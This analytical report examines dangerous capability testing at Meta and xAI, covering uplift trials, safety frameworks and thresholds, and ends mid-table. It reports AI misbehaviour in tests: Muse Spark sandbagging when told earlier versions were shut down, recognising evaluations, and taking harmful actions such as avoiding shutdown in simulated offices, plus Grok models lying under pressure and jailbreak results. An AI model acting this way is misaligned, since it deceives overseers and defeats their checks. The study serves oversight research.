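# Dangerous capability testing at AI developers with weak ties to the AI safety community

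## What is tested, who counts as weakly tied, and what could explain adoption

Dangerous capability testing checks whether an AI model can do things that would help cause mass harm. Testers might check whether the model can help a novice develop a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or act against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot stop (loss of control). They try to find the most the model can do, even if ordinary use would not reveal it. Developers run these tests mainly before release, and a worrying result should affect which safeguards they add or whether they release the model.

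Dangerous capability testing developed among people worried about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers add to their existing checks tests for harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only AI developers whose staff co-wrote the paper. The other co-authors came from universities and nonprofits, some of which belong to the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, nonprofits, funders and staff whose main concern is catastrophic AI risk.

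Most companies that now build capable models have weaker ties to the AI safety community. Whether they also test for dangerous capabilities, and why, helps show how robust the practice is. Testing that depends on a small network of people and money may never reach developers outside it, but the network matters less if competition, law or the models themselves give developers reason to test.

### One biology test from start to finish

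Anthropic published most of the steps in its testing of Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025. It began with a threat scenario in which the model significantly helps someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon and use it. Within that scenario, it concentrated on the biological risks with the largest consequences, such as pandemics.

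Laws, weapons treaties and the danger of publishing a recipe prevent anyone from testing such a scenario directly, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, so testers use stand-ins. One is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about practical laboratory problems from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. A random guess is right about once in 16 tries with four statements and about once in 1,000 with ten.

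Testers then use elicitation, which means adding tools, prompts, extra computing time or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) to bring out the most a model can do. For the VCT, Anthropic put ten solved examples in the prompt. In its wider biology testing it also gave the model search tools and time to reason at length, and where possible it used a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. Using that version matters because counting refusals as wrong answers understates what a model can do. In SecureBio's results, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two other biology sets.

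A raw score means little without a human baseline. SecureBio's experts averaged 22.1% on the test, and Anthropic set its threshold there. Opus 4 passed the threshold, but so did Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older and weaker Anthropic model. Anthropic concluded that the test had saturated, meaning it could no longer help distinguish recent models from one another.

The release decision therefore relied on harder tests, including an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a harmful or proxy task with and without the model. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the people with Opus 4 averaged 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic's own analysis put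 acceptable risk at a ratio of 2.8 or less and significant extra risk at 5 or more, so Opus 4 was within the acceptable range, and every participant still made critical errors. But the groups were small and each average had a spread of 13 points either way, so the true ratio could easily be above 2.8. Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out danger and released the model with stricter safeguards as a precaution.

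The company concedes that a written plan is a weak proxy for hands-on skill, materials and persistence. Ho and Berg (2025) examined the same doubt about developers' biology tests in general in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

A high score can also lead to a different decision. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts Beam, the company's first open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify), at 52% on the text-only part of the VCT, against 21.1% for experts. Yet the company rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" and released it. The rating depends on whether Beam adds materially to the risk from comparable open-weight models, two of which scored higher on the same questions. This relative threshold rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model, whereas Anthropic's is fixed to the performance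 of human experts. Timing matters for both kinds of threshold, and *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) argues for agreeing on the threshold while designing the test, before there are results to dispute.

### Dangerous ability and offensive output

A dangerous capability test examines what a model could do for someone who had got round its refusals. This differs from the older practice of testing for offensive or illegal output, which examines what a model produces when people use it. Shevlane and colleagues list checks that were already common in 2023, including those for gender and racial bias, toxicity, truthfulness and the recitation of copyrighted text.

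A model can have a dangerous capability and still refuse most requests to use it. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 2026, the model probably reached the "high risk" level for chemical and biological weapons before Meta added safeguards. The finished product scored 98% on a test of refusing hazardous biology requests. That score is reassuring about the product, but it doesn't change the finding about the model's underlying capability. A high refusal score is less reassuring for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can train it to stop refusing. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) therefore advises testers to try such fine-tuning themselves before the weights are released.

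A developer that publishes only refusal rates has not shown that it tests for dangerous capabilities. A safety framework is better evidence, though the title alone proves little. Such a framework is a company's published policy on which catastrophic risks it tests for and how it responds to the results. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, includes a framework from the Canadian developer Cohere. Cohere's framework covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Most of these harms are outside the scope of dangerous capability testing.

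### Ties to the safety community

Outsiders can observe five kinds of tie to the AI safety community: founders who came from it, funding from its donors and investors, safety staff with a background in it, advisers, and evaluators the company contracts to test its models. A weakly tied developer has few of these. Running a question set that a community organisation wrote is too loose a link to make a developer strongly tied, since any developer with access to the questions can do it.

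Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have strong ties to the AI safety community and serve as the comparison group. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a prominent funder of AI safety work, led Anthropic's first large investment round and was an early investor in DeepMind. In 2017, OpenAI received a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy, then the community's largest funder. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and METR says it had introduced the idea earlier that year. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

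xAI is only partly a weak-ties case. Its founder, Elon Musk, co-founded OpenAI and gave early money to AI safety research, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised the company. Testing at xAI is therefore poor evidence that the practice spreads without the community's help.

Meta has no history of ties to the AI safety community in its founding or funding. But for Muse Spark, it had its own preparedness and alignment staff and an outside test by Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI. Meta therefore ranks nearer the middle for ties to the community in 2026 than it did a few years earlier. Microsoft and Amazon have few ties of their own but are indirectly tied through their large investments in OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. NVIDIA, Mistral and Reflection AI rank lower. Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai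 and Moonshot, rank lowest, with hardly any known founders, funders or advisers from the community. This ranking is rough, and one senior hire can change a company's place in it.

### The yardstick

The first of three questions about each developer is whether it tests for catastrophic risk at all. Any published test counts, however limited. Private tests do not count because outsiders cannot check them, so a developer with a blank entry may still have tested privately. Even Anthropic withholds some of its CBRN results as too sensitive.

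Establishing when a company adopted testing requires two dates, those of its first published test and its first framework. A company can promise tests long before it runs any, or run them for years without a policy on how to respond to the results.

How thoroughly a developer tests comes down to five things:

- **Domains covered.** METR found biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research to be the most common concerns in the frameworks. Loss of control appears in fewer of them.
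- **Elicitation.** Without a serious effort here, a low score may reflect a lazy test. In December 2025 METR counted seven frameworks out of twelve that committed the developer to drawing out a model's full capabilities.
- **Helpful-only models.** These separate ability from willingness.
- **Outside testers.** What matters is who they were, and whether they had access before release.
- **A stated link to release.** Bengio and colleagues describe "if-then" commitments: if a model reaches a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability set in advance, then the developer adds particular safeguards or holds the model back. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) has a link of this sort, with release following from a finding that the remaining risk was "moderate or lower".

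Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes four forms of test: multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions whose answers a human scores, tasks that the model carries out as an agent, and uplift trials. The paper describes uplift trials as most useful when cheaper proxy tests leave it unclear how much a model would help a real attacker.

It would be unfair to hold weakly tied developers to a standard that the comparison group does not meet. The Future of Life Institute's table *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) credits only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with an uplift trial. It lists "None" for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and Meta, although Meta had published an uplift study of Llama 3 in 2024. Reporting is also incomplete. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares how three companies presented their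 VCT results. Google DeepMind omitted the human baseline for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Anthropic and OpenAI omitted confidence intervals for Opus 4 and o3.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

The natural first guess is that developers adopt the tests through the influence of the safety community, where the practice began. People would bring the practice into a company when a new head of safety insists on the tests, an adviser recommends them, or a contracted evaluator shows staff how to run them.

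Companies with weak ties to the safety community could also adopt testing by imitating others in the industry. Once the leading companies publish frameworks and test results, customers and governments come to expect them, and other companies copy the format. METR's March 2025 survey fits this explanation fairly well. It checked nine later frameworks for the components that the first three had shared, and found capability thresholds in six of them but a commitment to full elicitation in only four. Elicitation takes more staff and computing time than writing down a threshold. The survey isn't conclusive, however, because many of these companies had also signed the Seoul Commitments, voluntary pledges from May 2024 that called for such frameworks. Competition can also discourage testing. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers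 to less cautious rivals.

Legal pressure became a serious possible explanation for adoption only in 2025, with the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53. Its effects are hard to date because companies could have anticipated the rules and prepared earlier.

The last explanation is that developers adopt testing as their models become more capable. Whatever its ties to the safety community, a developer has little reason to run a bioweapons test on a model that can barely describe a virus, but a strong reason once its model outperforms virologists. Anthropic tightened its safeguards for Opus 4 because, as scores improved, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would seriously help would-be weapon makers. Weakly tied developers have since reached comparable scores. When Reflection AI ran SecureBio's questions on dangerous human pathogens on thirteen models, including ones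 from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot, the lowest score was 48.3%, compared with the experts' reference score of 31%. If rising capability drives adoption, those four companies should be testing by now.

| Explanation | Timing of adoption | Content of the tests | Likely holdouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-community influence | Soon after a company gains staff, advisers or evaluators from the community | The community's own concerns, such as loss of control, and costly methods such as helpful-only models | Developers without ties, however capable their models |
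| Industry imitation | Soon after rivals publish, or in a cluster after a joint pledge | The leaders' headings and benchmarks, with less of the expensive work behind them | Developers that do not compete for the same customers or standing |
| Legal pressure | Shortly before or after duties take effect | Whatever the rules list, at about the depth they require | Developers outside the law's reach |
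| Rising capability | When a developer's own models near expert level, whatever the year | Deeper as scores rise, starting where the model is strongest | Developers whose models lag behind |

These predictions overlap a good deal, and capability, law and peer pressure all grew over the same years, so the date a developer began testing will rarely identify one cause. Cases where the predictions differ are more useful, such as a capable developer with few ties and no legal duty to test. If it reports no testing, that is evidence against rising capability being enough to cause adoption, while thorough testing would be evidence that people from the safety community aren't indispensable. If a company tests less after its safety staff leave, even though its models keep improving, that would suggest the staff mattered.

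## Meta from Llama 2 to Muse Spark

In July 2023, when it released the open-weight model Llama 2, Meta published its first test of whether a model could help people make weapons. More than 350 people took part in red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its failures. Most of that work concerned offensive or illegal output, but Meta also checked whether Llama 2 could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Its paper on the model says in one sentence that the findings were "marginal" and that Meta had mitigated them. Meta published no questions, scores or human baseline, so this barely counts as a published test. Still, it came a year and a half before Meta's first safety framework.

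### The Llama 3 uplift studies

Meta went much further with Llama 3 in July 2024, when it reported two uplift trials. In the chemical and biological trial, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. Some teams had no formal training, and others had some practical experience in science or operations. The control teams used only the internet. The rest also had Llama 3, with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored how well each plan dealt with acquiring, producing, weaponising and delivering the agent, using a structured process to reduce bias. Meta found no significant uplift overall, for either size of Llama 3, or for either type of weapon.

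This was an expensive design that few developers had tried, but the reporting was weaker than the design. Meta ran a pilot study and calculated how many teams it needed, but it published neither the number of teams nor their scores, so readers can't tell how large an effect the trial might have missed. Meta also didn't report giving the teams a helpful-only version, which is a serious gap for an open-weight model.

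The cyber trial had 62 volunteers from Meta's staff, half experts in offensive security and half novices. Each attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a different challenge of similar difficulty with both the internet and the largest Llama 3 model. Neither group did significantly better with the model. Everyone used the model second, so practice should have improved their results with it, which makes the null result a little more convincing. In a separate test, Meta had Llama 3 attack a vulnerable computer by itself. The two model sizes, which made 20 and 23 attempts, found open ports but never broke in.

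No law required these trials, and Meta had no framework that called for them. The Seoul Commitments came only two months before the results, probably too late to have prompted a study with its own pilot. A more likely prompt is the pledge that Meta and six other companies made to the White House, three days after Llama 2's release, to test for biological, chemical and cyber risks. Meta also had examples to copy, since OpenAI and the research organisation RAND had both published biological uplift studies in January 2024. It had its own motive too, because critics said that releasing weights would arm terrorists, and a trial comparing Llama 3 with the internet answered them directly. Imitation and the political argument over open weights therefore explain the Llama 3 trials better than ties to the safety community do, though people from that community had helped put such tests on the agenda.

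### Three versions of the framework

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February 2025. The Llama 4 model card, published that April, described chemical, biological and cyber evaluations but gave no scores. Later that year, Meta published detailed tests of Code World Model, a fairly small open-weight research model for programming, and concluded that releasing the model was unlikely to add meaningfully to the risk from models already available.

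The framework also has a version 1.1, but Meta's change log omits it and goes from the original to the rewrite of 7 April 2026, which suggests that any revisions in 1.1 were minor. The rewrite, titled *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, changed nearly everything that matters for testing.

| | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks with thresholds | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
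| Models covered | Models that exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones | Models likely to be more capable in a risk area than Meta's earlier models or the leading ones, and any trained with at least 10^26 operations |
| Main standard for the upper thresholds | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | The model could "substantially contribute to" one |
| Response to high risk | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
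| Response to critical risk | Stop | Develop with mitigations |

The new text is stricter in two respects. First, the old definition of a covered model, read literally, exempted any developer that was behind the leaders, as Meta was for most of 2025. Second, the threshold for concern fell from a model that "uniquely enables" an attack to one that "substantially contributes" to it. Meta defines the former as an essential controlling factor in the attack, while the latter need only be a material factor, a description many more models could meet.

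The obvious criticism is that Meta gave up its promise to stop, and it applies more to the critical threshold than to the high one. For the high threshold, the change is smaller than the labels suggest, because the 2025 text already allowed Meta to reduce a model's risk to a moderate level and then release it. A model now reaches the critical threshold if continued development could itself contribute substantially to a catastrophe, or if deployment would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. In the second case, Meta may deploy the model only once mitigations have reduced the risk, although it has just found that it can't mitigate it. If Meta followed this rule faithfully, it would still hold the model back. But outsiders could easily check a commitment to stop, and it is much harder for them to check whether Meta considers its remaining risks acceptable.

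The framework assigns that judgement to two Meta employees, the Director of Alignment and Risk and the Chief AI Officer, who is also responsible for Meta's progress in AI. The timing also looks awkward, since Meta launched Muse Spark, which it judged high risk before safeguards, one day after the date on the new text.

### How Muse Spark reached "high risk"

Meta's assistant, Meta AI, runs on Muse Spark. Meta did not release the model's weights. The full safety report is dated 28 April, 20 days after the launch.

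Meta began its chemical and biological testing by measuring knowledge and skills that also have legitimate uses. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test, more than double the expert average. It scored 96.8% at designing DNA fragments that would join into a longer sequence, and 54.1% at altering such fragments to get past the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. Meta had no comparison for the screening task because rival models mostly refused it.

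A model might score high on such tests and still be unable to get an attacker past the hardest steps. Meta therefore worked with the British AI company Faculty on 44 tasks about those steps: 15 on chemical weapons, 16 on biological weapons and 13 on operational matters such as planning and avoiding detection. It ran them on a helpful-only version of Muse Spark. Even this version refused a fair number of tasks, because its training still included some safety data, so Meta added a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round refusals). Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, and another AI model marked the answers. Meta called a task "possibly enabling" if the answers averaged at least 50% of the points, and "likely enabling" if they averaged at least 70%.

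Muse Spark reached at least the lower mark on 10 of the 15 chemical tasks, 8 of the 16 biological ones and 12 of the 13 operational ones. A separate group of specialists reviewed some of the answers and agreed that the model could lower barriers for attackers. Meta concluded that Muse Spark without safeguards met the company's threshold for high risk.

The model had no internet access or other tools in the bottleneck tests, so the scores probably understate what a fully equipped version could do. But they could also be too high, because the experts could not agree on which mistakes would ruin an attack, and Meta left such critical failures out of the reported scores. An answer with one such mistake could still earn most of the points. Meta also ran no human uplift trial for chemical and biological risks this time, so its 2024 testing was more demanding in that respect.

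An unnamed open-weight model did about as well as Muse Spark, reaching the lower mark on 8 chemical, 9 biological and 12 operational tasks. Meta had judged Code World Model by comparing it with other open models, as Reflection AI did with Beam. But Meta judged Muse Spark mainly on its absolute performance and kept the high rating.

### The safeguards

Because Meta rated the model high risk, it had to reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" before release. Meta trained the model to refuse and added systems that detect persistent misuse and look for suspicious patterns in a user's activity over time. It published few details about those systems, arguing that attackers could use the information.

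Outsiders can judge only the refusals. SecureBio had marked 63 questions in the virology test as ones a model should decline, and Meta AI declined 86.7% of them, against 47.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.6% for GPT-5.4. Meta then wrapped hazardous biology requests in five standard jailbreaks, and the assistant still refused more than 90% of the time. But Meta applied these jailbreaks in the same way to every request, while a determined attacker would adjust to each refusal. When Meta tried adaptive attacks on the underlying model, using general forbidden requests, 44.6% succeeded, compared with 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

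That figure shows why a test with fixed attacks is weak evidence that the safeguards would hold, though it isn't the success rate for biology requests to the finished product, which has extra protections. Meta's formal requirement is also lenient. As an example of its release criteria, Meta asks for safe responses to 80% of requests on one biology benchmark and to 40% when the requests come with typical attacks, so an assistant could pass while responding unsafely to more than half of the attacks.

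### Cyberattacks and loss of control

Under the new framework, if a model solves at least 75% of simple hacking puzzles in any category, given ten attempts at each, Meta treats it as high risk until it has been through harder tests. Muse Spark averaged 79% on one public set of 40 such puzzles, so Meta had to run the harder tests.

Irregular, a company that tests the offensive cyber skills of AI models, ran some of the cyber tests with its own tools. Muse Spark solved 19 of 27 tasks that each required a single attack skill. It completed none of the ten scenarios that required moving through several machines, even with 20 tries at each. Irregular's *Assessing Meta's Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model handled well-known techniques but did not consistently combine them into longer operations. Meta rated the cyber risk moderate, which was consistent with these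 results and with the model's standing among its rivals. At finding flaws in real open-source software, Muse Spark succeeded on the first attempt 43.5% of the time, compared with 66.6% for Claude Opus 4.6.

For loss of control, Meta asked whether the model could undermine testing before release or monitoring afterwards, which both help keep AI systems in check. Testing could fail if AI sped up research so much that evaluators fell behind. Muse Spark scored below both of Meta's thresholds for that risk. It won a medal in 15.8% of a set of machine-learning competitions (the threshold was 60%) and solved 42.9% of a set of long programming tasks (the threshold was about 50%).

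Testing could also fail if a model deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. When Meta told Muse Spark to underperform on chemical and biological questions, its scores on them fell by about 32 percentage points, while its general knowledge scores hardly changed. A simple monitor of its reasoning detected more than 90% of these cases. Meta then gave the model a motive to underperform without instructing it to, for instance by telling it that earlier versions had been shut down for showing too much expertise. Scores fell by about 4% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in two of six question sets. Meta called this emerging evidence of self-directed sandbagging, but did not think the effect was large enough to undermine the other results.

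Apollo Research tested a near-final version of Muse Spark and found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had seen, meaning that the model often recognised it was in a test. Muse Spark called some scenarios "alignment traps" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because someone was evaluating it. Apollo could not establish whether this awareness changed the model's behaviour. In its own follow-up, Meta found some effect on behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which tested dangerous capabilities. Meta bases its reassurance partly on how rarely the model mentioned tests in its written reasoning during the chemical and biological evaluations, but concedes that a sufficiently strategic model could leave such thoughts out of that reasoning.

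Another result deserves more attention than Meta's moderate rating suggests. In simulated office settings that give an AI agent a reason to do harm, such as avoiding shutdown, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did. Meta's framework gives 50% as an example of a ceiling for this test, and applies the ceiling only to models that have already reached certain levels of ability.

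Irregular and Apollo ran their own tests. Most of the other outside organisations that Meta credits (SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty and the consultancy Frontier Design) instead helped it design, validate and interpret chemical and biological tests. Their expertise probably improved the work, but their help was not an independent assessment of the high-risk finding.

### Later Muse models

Meta has kept publishing results, though with uneven depth. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) covers only some of the earlier tests for a version that reasons for longer and uses several agents at once. Meta assumed that hacking ability had not changed and did not measure it again, because users could reach this version only through a chat window without the tools needed for hacking. Skipping the test is reasonable as long as the product stays this limited.

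Muse Spark 1.1, released in July 2026, was a bigger step because outside developers could now build it into their own software. Meta found that the model's first-attempt success rate on the 40 hacking puzzles had risen from 65.4% to 92.9% in about three months, and on real software flaws from 43.5% to 59%. It succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts at the long attack scenarios, against 26% for GPT-5.5. Although Meta could have cited that low score to avoid a high-risk label, it said for the first time that it could not rule out high cyber risk without safeguards, and it added protections before release. The rate of harmful actions in the simulated office settings fell from 47.7% to 1.1%, although the model also scored much higher on a test of situational awareness. Meta referred readers back to its April results on the attack bottlenecks for chemical and biological weapons.

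Meta launched Muse Wonder in October with a model card and promised a full report "soon". Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that Meta again could not rule out high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and again judged the risk with safeguards to be moderate or lower.

### Why testing expanded in 2026

In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta says it tested Muse Spark before and after applying protections because of the model's advanced reasoning. The scores partly support this explanation. Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1% on the virology test when Meta ran it for comparison, about half of Muse Spark's score. But that was already above the expert average, and Llama 4 also beat the experts' reference score on dangerous human pathogens. If outperforming human experts were enough to trigger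 thorough published testing, Meta should have published such testing with Llama 4. The virology test became public only in the month of Llama 4's release, which partly excuses Meta. Capability makes it harder to explain why Meta tested Code World Model in detail, since that model was much less capable than Muse Spark.

Meta's move away from open weights made a finding of high risk much less of an obstacle to release. With a closed model, Meta can rely on refusals and monitoring, and can tighten both after release. Neither safeguard would be reliable for an open-weight model, so the same finding would probably have blocked publication. Meta also did not test what attackers could achieve by retraining Muse Spark, because they would not have the weights. Its framework requires extra training to draw out dangerous abilities before any open release, so releasing a Muse model's weights would be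 a good test of Meta's commitment. As of October, Meta had not said whether it would publish Muse Wonder's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*).

Legal pressure clearly influenced the framework. Meta had refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice, but California's SB 53 took effect three months before the rewrite. The framework's threshold of 10^26 operations matches the Californian law, as do its promises to give authorities summaries of the risks from internal use and to protect staff who report a "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety". The law can therefore explain much of what Meta discloses and to whom. It doesn't explain the 44 custom weapons tasks or the experiments on sandbagging, because SB 53 lets developers choose their tests.

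New leadership is the best explanation for that extra work. Muse Spark was Meta's first model since it hired Alexandr Wang as chief AI officer (Kahn 2026, *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*). Wang had run the data company Scale AI, and some of its safety researchers also moved to Meta. Meta also tested Muse Spark with PropensityBench, which the University of Maryland developed with Scale AI (University of Maryland, *UMD Framework Used to Test Safety of Meta's New AI Model*). Loss of control is a central concern of the safety community, and Meta's framework did not cover it before these people arrived. SB 53 also covers models that escape their developers' control, so the law could explain the loss of control heading, but not the depth of the tests or the decision to bring in Apollo.

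Meta ran the Llama 3 trials before its new leaders arrived, so they did not start its testing. They also approved the framework that dropped the word "stop". The most plausible explanation is that a more capable, closed model gave Meta both a reason to look for high risk and a way to release the model after finding it, while SB 53 set a minimum for disclosure and the new staff took the testing well beyond it. If so, the work on loss of control is the part most likely to shrink when those staff leave.

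## xAI from no framework to published model cards

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and for almost two years the company had no public safety framework. xAI had links to the AI safety community that Meta lacked, yet Meta published its first tests of weapons-related AI capabilities two years before xAI did. xAI became SpaceXAI in 2026, after Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought it.

### A draft for future models

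xAI published a draft framework in February 2025. It had signed the Seoul Commitments, which asked companies to have one ready for a summit that month. xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* listed public question sets and hacking challenges that the company planned to run before releasing a model, with an example limit for each. xAI would count its safeguards as adequate only if its model, Grok, stayed within the limits. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) the example limit was 15%, below both the human experts' average and the 35.4% that the best model had reached by January 2025. To meet a limit that low, Grok would have had to refuse or fail questions that rival models could already answer.

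The limits were only placeholders, though, and the draft applied to "future models not currently in development". According to a data disclosure attached to xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), the company began training Grok 3 and Grok 4 around September 2024, so the draft covered neither. Of the models in that disclosure, only Grok 4.1 began training late enough to be covered, around May 2025.

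xAI promised an updated version within three months. A reissued draft repeated the promise and added that Grok could answer otherwise restricted requests if the information was easy to find online. The company then missed its own date in May, and the next version appeared on 20 August.

### The dispute over Grok 4

By then Grok 4 was already on sale. Musk and several researchers unveiled it in a livestream on the night of 9 July, which Axios covered in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). They presented its benchmark scores but published no model card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, called such cards an industry standard and contrasted the omission with Musk's warnings that AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Dan Hendrycks, the company's adviser from the Center for AI Safety, responded to the criticism by saying that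 xAI had run dangerous capability tests on Grok 4, but xAI had not published them, so nobody outside the company could check.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) followed on 20 August, six weeks after the release. It makes Hendrycks's statement plausible without confirming it. The scores describe the versions that customers were using in August, and xAI did not say which tests it had run before the launch.

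Grok 4 scored high on the text-only part of the VCT, with 60% in the version for software developers and 71% in the web version. It also beat experts at finding the mistake in altered laboratory protocols, by 47% to 38.4%. xAI called biology the "area of highest concern". It said it had removed safeguards for these tests but did not say whether it had used a true helpful-only model or had only switched off filters and instructions.

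In response, xAI added filters that block detailed help with critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting round supply controls or growing animal viruses. It had identified those steps with SecureBio, RAND, the US standards agency NIST and the Engineering Biology Research Consortium. This is the clearest case in xAI's model cards of a test result leading to a safeguard. Grok 4 also solved 43% of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, a public set. Unnamed outside testers found it weaker than a human professional at complete attacks, so xAI relied on ordinary refusals for hacking requests. The company did not test for radiological or nuclear risks, arguing that governments already restrict the information and materials.

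xAI also reported that Grok 4 answered at most 1% of harmful requests, even when they came with jailbreaks. Microsoft, which sells access to the model, got less flattering results. Microsoft's *Grok 4* page describes the model as "less aligned" than others Microsoft had evaluated, with lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. xAI's figures depended on a system prompt (standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation), which may explain part of the gap. They also contained an error. In November, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) disclosed that earlier refusal tests had used only English prompts, although the company had described them as covering six languages. With all six, the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 answered 7% of plain harmful requests.

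### A limit on lying

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), published on the same day as the Grok 4 card, dropped the draft's example limits on ability and set two limits on behaviour. A released system had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, taken from a private set that xAI had built with SecureBio. For loss of control, a model's dishonesty rate on a test called MASK had to stay below one in two. Neither is a capability threshold: a model could become much better at virology without coming any closer to breaching them.

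MASK checks whether a model will contradict its own apparent beliefs under pressure. For each of 1,000 questions, the tester records the model's answer in a situation that gives it a reason to lie, then asks about the same fact in a separate, neutral setting to find the model's apparent belief. A model counts as dishonest on a question if its neutral answers are consistent and its answer under pressure explicitly contradicts them, so honest mistakes don't count. Grok 4 was dishonest on 43% of the questions, even with a system prompt telling it to be honest.

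In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman objected that MASK results reveal little about catastrophic misalignment and called the 50% limit "comically bad". The objection is largely right. The danger is that a capable agent might deceive its overseers during a long task, disable their monitoring or copy itself to other machines, and MASK tests for none of this. A model can fail MASK by playing a role assigned by the prompt, while a scheming model could pass by being honest whenever it suspected a test. In xAI's defence, developers rely partly on what a model tells them, and a published number gives outsiders something to check. But a limit that allows a model to lie on almost half the questions offers little assurance even about honesty.

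xAI broke its own limit within a week. It published its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), for a coding model, on 26 August, and Stein-Perlman points out that the model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%. xAI released the model anyway. It argued that Grok Code Fast 1 had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. According to Stein-Perlman, the company never directly acknowledged the breach. He also questioned the threat model behind the second argument, with good reason, since an agent that writes and runs code has more ways to escape control than a chatbot does.

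Later models stayed just under the limit. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* page reports a rate of 47% for that model, and Grok 4.1 reached 49%. xAI then changed the test, and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports 27% on a modified version. For the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), xAI stopped counting obvious role-play as lying, and the rates dropped to 0.67% and 1.90%. The new grading is defensible, and by adopting it xAI concedes that the old test partly measured willingness to play a part. But xAI gave no scores for these models under the old grading, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from greater honesty. xAI also described the Grok 4.5 result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

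### Two revisions of the framework

xAI revised the framework on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and wrote that the new text complied with the law. It replaced its own definition of a catastrophe, which began at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, with the law's, which begins at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or the same damage. It also promised to review risks such as evasion of oversight before using a model widely inside the company. Little else changed. Both limits stayed, and so did most of the wording. xAI even left a page number and a footnote from the August document in the middle of a paragraph.

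xAI substantially rewrote its framework in the version of 30 June 2026. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) takes its four main risks from the EU's Code of Practice: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It does not mention SB 53. xAI now promises to release a model only if it finds all these risks acceptable, to run evaluations before any public release, and to do a full assessment at least once a year. As written, these commitments tie release to testing more broadly than the two old limits did.

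The rewrite also removed most of what outsiders could have used to check the company, including the limits on lying and on restricted questions, the list of tests xAI would run, and the names of SecureBio, RAND and its other partners. The new version refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" but gives no figures for them. Regulators may have received a fuller version. The public can still check whether xAI publishes tests but no longer knows what result would stop a release.

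### The cards from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6

In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute judged xAI on Grok 4.1. It therefore missed the company's most serious work on loss of control, which was in the Grok 4.20 card and had been public since April.

| | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
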